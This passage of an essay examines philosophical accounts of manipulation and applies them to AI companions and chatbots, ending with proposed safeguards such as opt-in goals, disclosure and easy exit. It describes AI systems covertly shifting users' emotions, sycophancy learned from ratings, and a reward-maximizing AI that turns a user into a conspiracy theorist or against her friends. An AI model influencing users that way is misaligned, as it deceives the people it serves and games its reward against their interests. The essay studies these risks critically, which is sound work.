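The philosopher Robert Noggle, in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), compares manipulation to adjusting a person's "psychological levers," mainly belief, desire and emotion. Each has its own ideals. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. For Noggle, manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these ideals. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello by making him believe that his faithful wife is betraying him and feel unjustified jealousy.

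This account is attractive because it doesn't condemn every appeal to emotion. If the daughter said something cruel to her mother, a companion that makes her feel guilty about it may only be helping her see what she did. If the remark was harmless, the same guilt would be a mistake, and deliberately causing it would be manipulation.

In Noggle's original version, whether a feeling is a mistake depends on the manipulator's own view. So a bigot who frightens a user about immigrants isn't manipulating the user if the bigot sincerely thinks the fear is appropriate. Other philosophers use an objective standard, which avoids this result but requires agreement about how people ought to feel about immigrants.

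Nagging is a counterexample to both versions. A teenager can nag for a new phone until the parents give in, without making them believe anything false or feel anything inappropriate. Noggle has since broadened the theory into what he calls the Mistake Account, most recently in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026). It treats giving in against one's better judgment as a mistake too, so it can include pressure as well as trickery. Still, some parents may reasonably decide that peace at home is worth buying the phone, in which case they aren't acting against their better judgment.

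### Indifference to reasons

Klenk instead proposes that a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons to do so. He first called this influence "careless" and later changed the term to "indifference," because many manipulators plan carefully.

This account can explain manipulation that nobody planned. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the example of a website owner whose software tries out different designs and automatically keeps whichever sells the most. The winning design may trick customers, even though the owner only wanted more sales. The same goes for sycophancy that a model learns from users' ratings, which reward pleasing replies whether or not they contain good reasons.

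However, the test counts a lot of innocent behavior as manipulation. A parent who makes a game of putting on a toddler's coat doesn't care whether the game reveals any reasons for wearing it. Klenk accepts that parents manipulate young children and suspects that it is often permissible. The same reasoning seems to apply to someone who plays a sad friend's favorite song to cheer them up. On this account, calling something manipulation doesn't show that it was wrong.

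### Four questions about AI systems

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, are mainly interested in systems that influence people in ways their designers didn't intend. They don't settle on one definition, but break the problem into four parts:

- **Incentives.** Does changing people increase the reward that the system receives in training?
- **Intent.** Does the system behave as if it were planning to influence people in order to reach a goal, or did the influence happen by chance?
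- **Covertness.** How unaware are people of the way the system is trying to change them?
- **Harm.** Are people worse off than they would have been without the influence?

"Intent" here describes a pattern of behavior. It doesn't imply that the system has a mind, and it doesn't excuse the designers.

Separating these questions lets engineers act on one without settling the others. For example, they can stop rewarding a model for keeping users online while philosophers still disagree about what counts as harm.

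Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully accept it and coerced if they don't. Janice is a counterexample here too. She didn't welcome her father's guilt trip, but he didn't coerce her, since she could still have gone to New York.

Harm is also hard to judge because people change anyway. The right comparison is with how they would have changed without the AI, which nobody can observe. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that people with different politics will disagree about which changes are harmful.

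### How the accounts apply to companions and chatbots

The table applies the accounts to three cases that researchers have studied and to the hypothetical empathy companion.

| Case | Hidden influence | Faulty beliefs or emotions | Indifference to reasons | Incentives, intent, covertness, harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for transgender rights | Partly: its aim was easy to see, but not its use of people's answers | Only if it passed off invented stories as true | Probably, if it chose arguments only because they would work | Clear intent, partly covert, harm disputed |
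| Chatbot that played a Republican | Partly: people knew its role, but probably not the purpose | Probably not, since beliefs became more accurate | Less when it explained views than when it used charm | Clear intent, partly covert, little sign of harm |
| Sycophantic adviser | No, because nobody intended it | No attempt to mislead, though users may end up mistaken | Yes, if training favored whatever pleased users | Clear incentive, intent doubtful, harm likely in some quarrels |
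| Companion that secretly raises empathy | Yes | Not if the empathy suits the situation | Depends on the method | Clear intent, covert, harm uncertain |

The accounts disagree most about the sycophantic adviser and the empathy companion. For Susser and colleagues, the empathy companion is clearly manipulative, but the adviser isn't, because nobody set out to influence its user. Klenk's test may give the opposite answers. When the companion asks the daughter what her mother was worried about, it helps her find reasons to forgive, even though the company's plan is secret, but when it waits until she is in a forgiving mood, it is using whatever works rather than helping her find reasons.

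The question about incentives also doesn't cover goals set by written instructions. In the experiments, the chatbot for transgender rights got its goal this way, not from its training. Anyone who can write such instructions can give a model a new goal in minutes, so examining a model's training won't reveal everything it might try to do to users.

Choosing one account of manipulation may not be necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Barnhill's suggestion that, for many practical purposes, people should identify the feature that bothers them and ask whether it is wrong. Secrecy, false content, indifference to reasons and harm are separate faults, and a companion can have any of them without the rest. The empathy companion's most obvious fault is secrecy. The sycophantic adviser hides much less, but it can convince users that they have nothing to apologize for when they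 do.

### The case for influencing people on purpose

No companion is neutral. When a user complains about her mother, her companion can agree, disagree, ask a question or change the subject, and any of these might affect how she feels. Since its designers have to choose how it responds, they might as well choose what does the most good.

People make the same argument for nudges, which are subtle changes to how options appear that steer people without forcing them. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, so it may as well be fruit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other. This doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some influence is inevitable is a good reason to design companions carefully, but it doesn't justify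 every deliberate influence, and it is no reason to keep one secret.

A stronger argument is that prejudice harms people outside the conversation. If a landlord's companion makes him less hostile to immigrants, some of them may find it easier to rent a home. One can object that a company shouldn't try to improve its users for their own good, but that objection is weaker when the users' prejudices harm other people.

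Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong. An interrogator seems justified in manipulating a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A common view is that manipulation usually counts against an action even when something else outweighs it, so it would still be better to find the bomb without manipulating anyone. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't even typically bad, because people constantly use it to ease awkwardness and calm each other's insecurities.

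The stakes with chatbots are much lower than with bombs. The chatbot for transgender rights had only a small effect, which may not have lasted. The harm that prejudice does is a good reason to argue with prejudiced people, but it hardly justifies deceiving them when the benefit is so small and open persuasion is available.

Deliberate influence also doesn't have to push people toward a conclusion. Philosophers have proposed AI "Socratic assistants" that would help people think about moral questions by asking for their reasons, supplying facts and pointing out inconsistencies. If a user said that immigrants are lazy, the assistant might ask about immigrants she has worked with. Such an assistant does well on Klenk's test because its purpose is to bring out reasons. But its designers decide which opinions it questions. An assistant that asked for evidence whenever the user criticized immigrants,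 and never when she praised them, would be steering her too.

### The case against it

Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good without their agreement. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) sets out two objections that apply to paternalistic coercion as well as to manipulation. The first, from Kant's moral philosophy, is that such treatment insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The second is about welfare. People usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do, so outsiders who choose for them will often choose badly.

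The objection about welfare is especially convincing for families. The daughter may keep her distance because her mother used to hit her, and she has never told the companion about it. A company that raised empathy in all its users would be pushing her back toward someone who hurt her. A woman with a controlling boyfriend may already have too much sympathy for his excuses. So raising empathy would harm some users, even though it sounds like the safest goal a company could choose.

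Manipulation can occasionally support a person's own choice. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Many people would think the friend did the right thing, though stopping her honestly would have been better. The friend was helping her keep to a decision she had already made, whereas an AI that hears one side of a quarrel and tells a user that her partner is "toxic" may be making the decision for her.

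Users also tell companions things they tell almost nobody else. Susser and colleagues describe a 2017 newspaper report, based on internal Facebook documents, that the company could infer from teenagers' activity when they felt "insecure" or "useless." Facebook said it had never used this ability to target advertisements. A company with a popular companion app wouldn't have to infer these feelings, because users would tell the companion directly.

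Users tell AI companions about other people because they want comfort or advice. A companion that uses what they said to change their opinion of somebody breaches their trust, even if it does so for a good cause. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation, when it is wrong, violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved. If so, a companion that presents itself as a confidant should meet a higher standard than an advertisement, which nobody expects to be on their side.

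The power of whoever decides how someone's feelings should change also matters. A friend who tries to soften the daughter's feelings toward her mother influences one person, and her other friends may disagree with him. A company could change what a companion tells millions of people by editing one set of instructions. Sunstein's *Manipulation* describes a similar case, in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week in 2012. Facebook showed some of them fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones to see whether this would change the emotions they expressed.

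Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than people ordinarily apply to each other. One good reason to agree is that a single company can reach so many people.

### Reversing the direction

One way to test these arguments is to keep the method and reverse the goal. Suppose somebody approves of a companion that secretly makes its users warmer toward immigrants, but would be appalled by one that secretly made them colder. Their approval must depend on the goal. That may be reasonable, since hostility to immigrants does damage that goodwill doesn't. But they can't defend the first companion by saying its method is harmless.

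The argument that no companion is neutral has a weakness, because a company that wanted its users to dislike immigrants could use it just as well as one that wanted the opposite. The argument from harm to third parties justifies influence in only one direction, because it depends on who gets hurt. However, the company has to judge this correctly, and one with hostile views would presumably claim that immigrants were doing the harm.

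The objections about trust, power and paternalism hold whichever way the companion shifts users' feelings. A company might believe that adults should be more independent of their parents, and its companion might secretly make users a little cooler toward theirs. Some users would benefit, but most people would probably still object at once. Those who didn't object to the empathy companion might ask themselves whether they simply liked its results.

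Critics should try the test as well. Someone who dislikes the chatbot that argues for transgender rights could imagine one that uses the same profiles and simulated stories to argue for their own opinion. If they wouldn't mind that chatbot, they object to the original's message rather than its methods.

Open persuasion passes the test much more easily. Most people can accept a chatbot arguing for more immigration or for less, as long as users know it is trying to persuade them and have chosen to talk to it.

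### When the user's values change

People's later approval can itself be a result of the influence, so the fact that the daughter was glad she called her mother may count less in the company's favor than it seems to.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem mathematically. In one example, an AI can turn a man, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. At first Bob hates this and scores it −100. Once converted, he loves it and scores it +100. Suppose the AI maximizes the total of Bob's scores as he gives them. If it converts him, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. Over any period longer than two steps, it therefore does best by converting him, even though he would originally have wanted it never to do so.

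The same thing could happen to a companion user's feelings about her friends. Suppose she values an evening with friends at 7 points and one with her companion at 4. Each week she spends five evenings with friends and two with the companion. Over several months, the companion encourages her to notice how little her friends understand her. She comes to value an evening with them at 3 and one with the companion at 6, and she now spends all seven evenings with the companion. (These numbers are invented.)

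| Weekly total | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| By her earlier values | 5 × 7 + 2 × 4 = 43 | 7 × 4 = 28 |
| By her later values | 5 × 3 + 2 × 6 = 27 | 7 × 6 = 42 |
| By her values at the time | 43 | 42 |
| Evenings with the companion only, by her values at the time | 2 × 4 = 8 | 7 × 6 = 42 |

She has lost 15 points a week by her earlier values and gained 15 by her later ones. If a researcher asked her each week how satisfied she was with her evenings, the total would barely change, so the survey would hardly reflect the loss of her friends.

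The company sees only the last row, because its users rate their conversations with the companion and not their evenings with friends. That score has risen from 8 to 42. If the company trained the companion to raise the score, the training would reward the companion for putting her off her friends, although nobody at the company wanted that. Training it to raise her satisfaction with all her evenings wouldn't have this effect here, since that total falls slightly, but the company would need to know about evenings when she wasn't using its product.

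Training a companion on the values its user started with would discourage it from turning her against her friends, but it could also prevent changes for the better. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot built around the current preferences of a man called Charlie. If Charlie approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Similarly, a companion that kept to a user's original opinions would help preserve any prejudice among them.

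We can't tell from the numbers alone which values should take priority. Suppose the labels were swapped, so that a lonely user at first valued the companion at 7 and friends at 4, and later the companion at 3 and friends at 6. The arithmetic would be the same, but most people would call this an improvement. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that Bob's story can be retold so that the influence seems desirable, without changing the mathematics.

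"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight rules for deciding which of a person's values an AI should serve, and finds problems with all of them. The most cautious rule allows the AI to influence someone only if the result is at least as good as having no AI, judged by every set of values the person holds or might come to hold. This rule would stop a companion from turning a user against her friends. It might let a companion help a daughter make up with her mother, if she already wanted to and would still be glad afterward. But it would often prevent the AI from doing anything. It could rule out any attempt to make a bigot less prejudiced, because the change could be worse by his present values, and the people he is prejudiced against would have no say.

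### What safeguards can do

The most useful safeguard is probably to let users choose the goal. The daughter might tell her companion, "Help me get along better with my mother," or select this from a list. She would then have agreed to the goal before the companion could change her mind. Carroll and colleagues note that people can meaningfully consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. They suggest asking users beforehand what they want, and afterward whether they approve of how they have changed. Both questions matter because the influence itself may lead users to approve afterward, and users can't take account beforehand of what they will learn along the way.

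The user's choice has to be real, so a sentence in the terms of service about "supporting healthy relationships" wouldn't count. The user also can't consent for other people. The daughter can agree to hear more about her mother's side, but not to having her mother's private messages analyzed.

Opt-in goals would also do the least for the people hurt most by prejudice, because the most prejudiced people are the least likely to ask for help. Open argument can still reach some people who would never choose such a goal, and laws against discrimination can restrain what the rest do.

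Disclosure is easier to require, but it can mean telling users that they are talking to an AI, that the AI has a particular goal, or that it is using a particular tactic at that moment. Most existing rules cover only the first. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, labeling advice as AI-generated did not significantly weaken its influence, but people might react differently to learning the purpose of the advice.

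*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests whether an interface that exposes an AI's manipulative tactics during a conversation affects how far the user's beliefs shift. It builds on a study by Shen and colleagues, in which AI agents with hidden incentives changed people's beliefs during everyday advice conversations. The interface is much closer to what a companion's users would need, though the study measures short-term changes in belief rather than gradual changes in how someone feels about a friend.

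If influence works just as well when users are told about it, honest companies lose nothing by disclosing it, but disclosure also wouldn't protect users much from dishonest companies. Klenk gives the example of Zaire, an expert in online marketing who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she is seeing them, yet she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. A user who knows that her companion flatters her might likewise still believe what it tells her about her mother.

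What a companion says must also be accurate. It shouldn't invent a grateful immigrant or a mother who came to accept her transgender son and present them as real. But true statements can also manipulate. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real recent crashes. A companion could remind the daughter of every unkind thing her mother has said, quote each one correctly, and never mention the time her mother drove all night to help her. Checking each statement wouldn't reveal the problem, so somebody would have to look at what the companion chose to bring up over many conversations.

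Finally, users should be able to leave easily. Klenk mentions the "roach motel," a design that makes canceling a service so tiring that people often give up, even though they can see what is happening. A companion might be hard to leave even with a simple cancel button, because its users may be fond of it and would lose months of shared memories. Users should therefore be able to turn off a companion's goal, such as improving a relationship, without giving up the companion. This would help only users who had been told about the goal.
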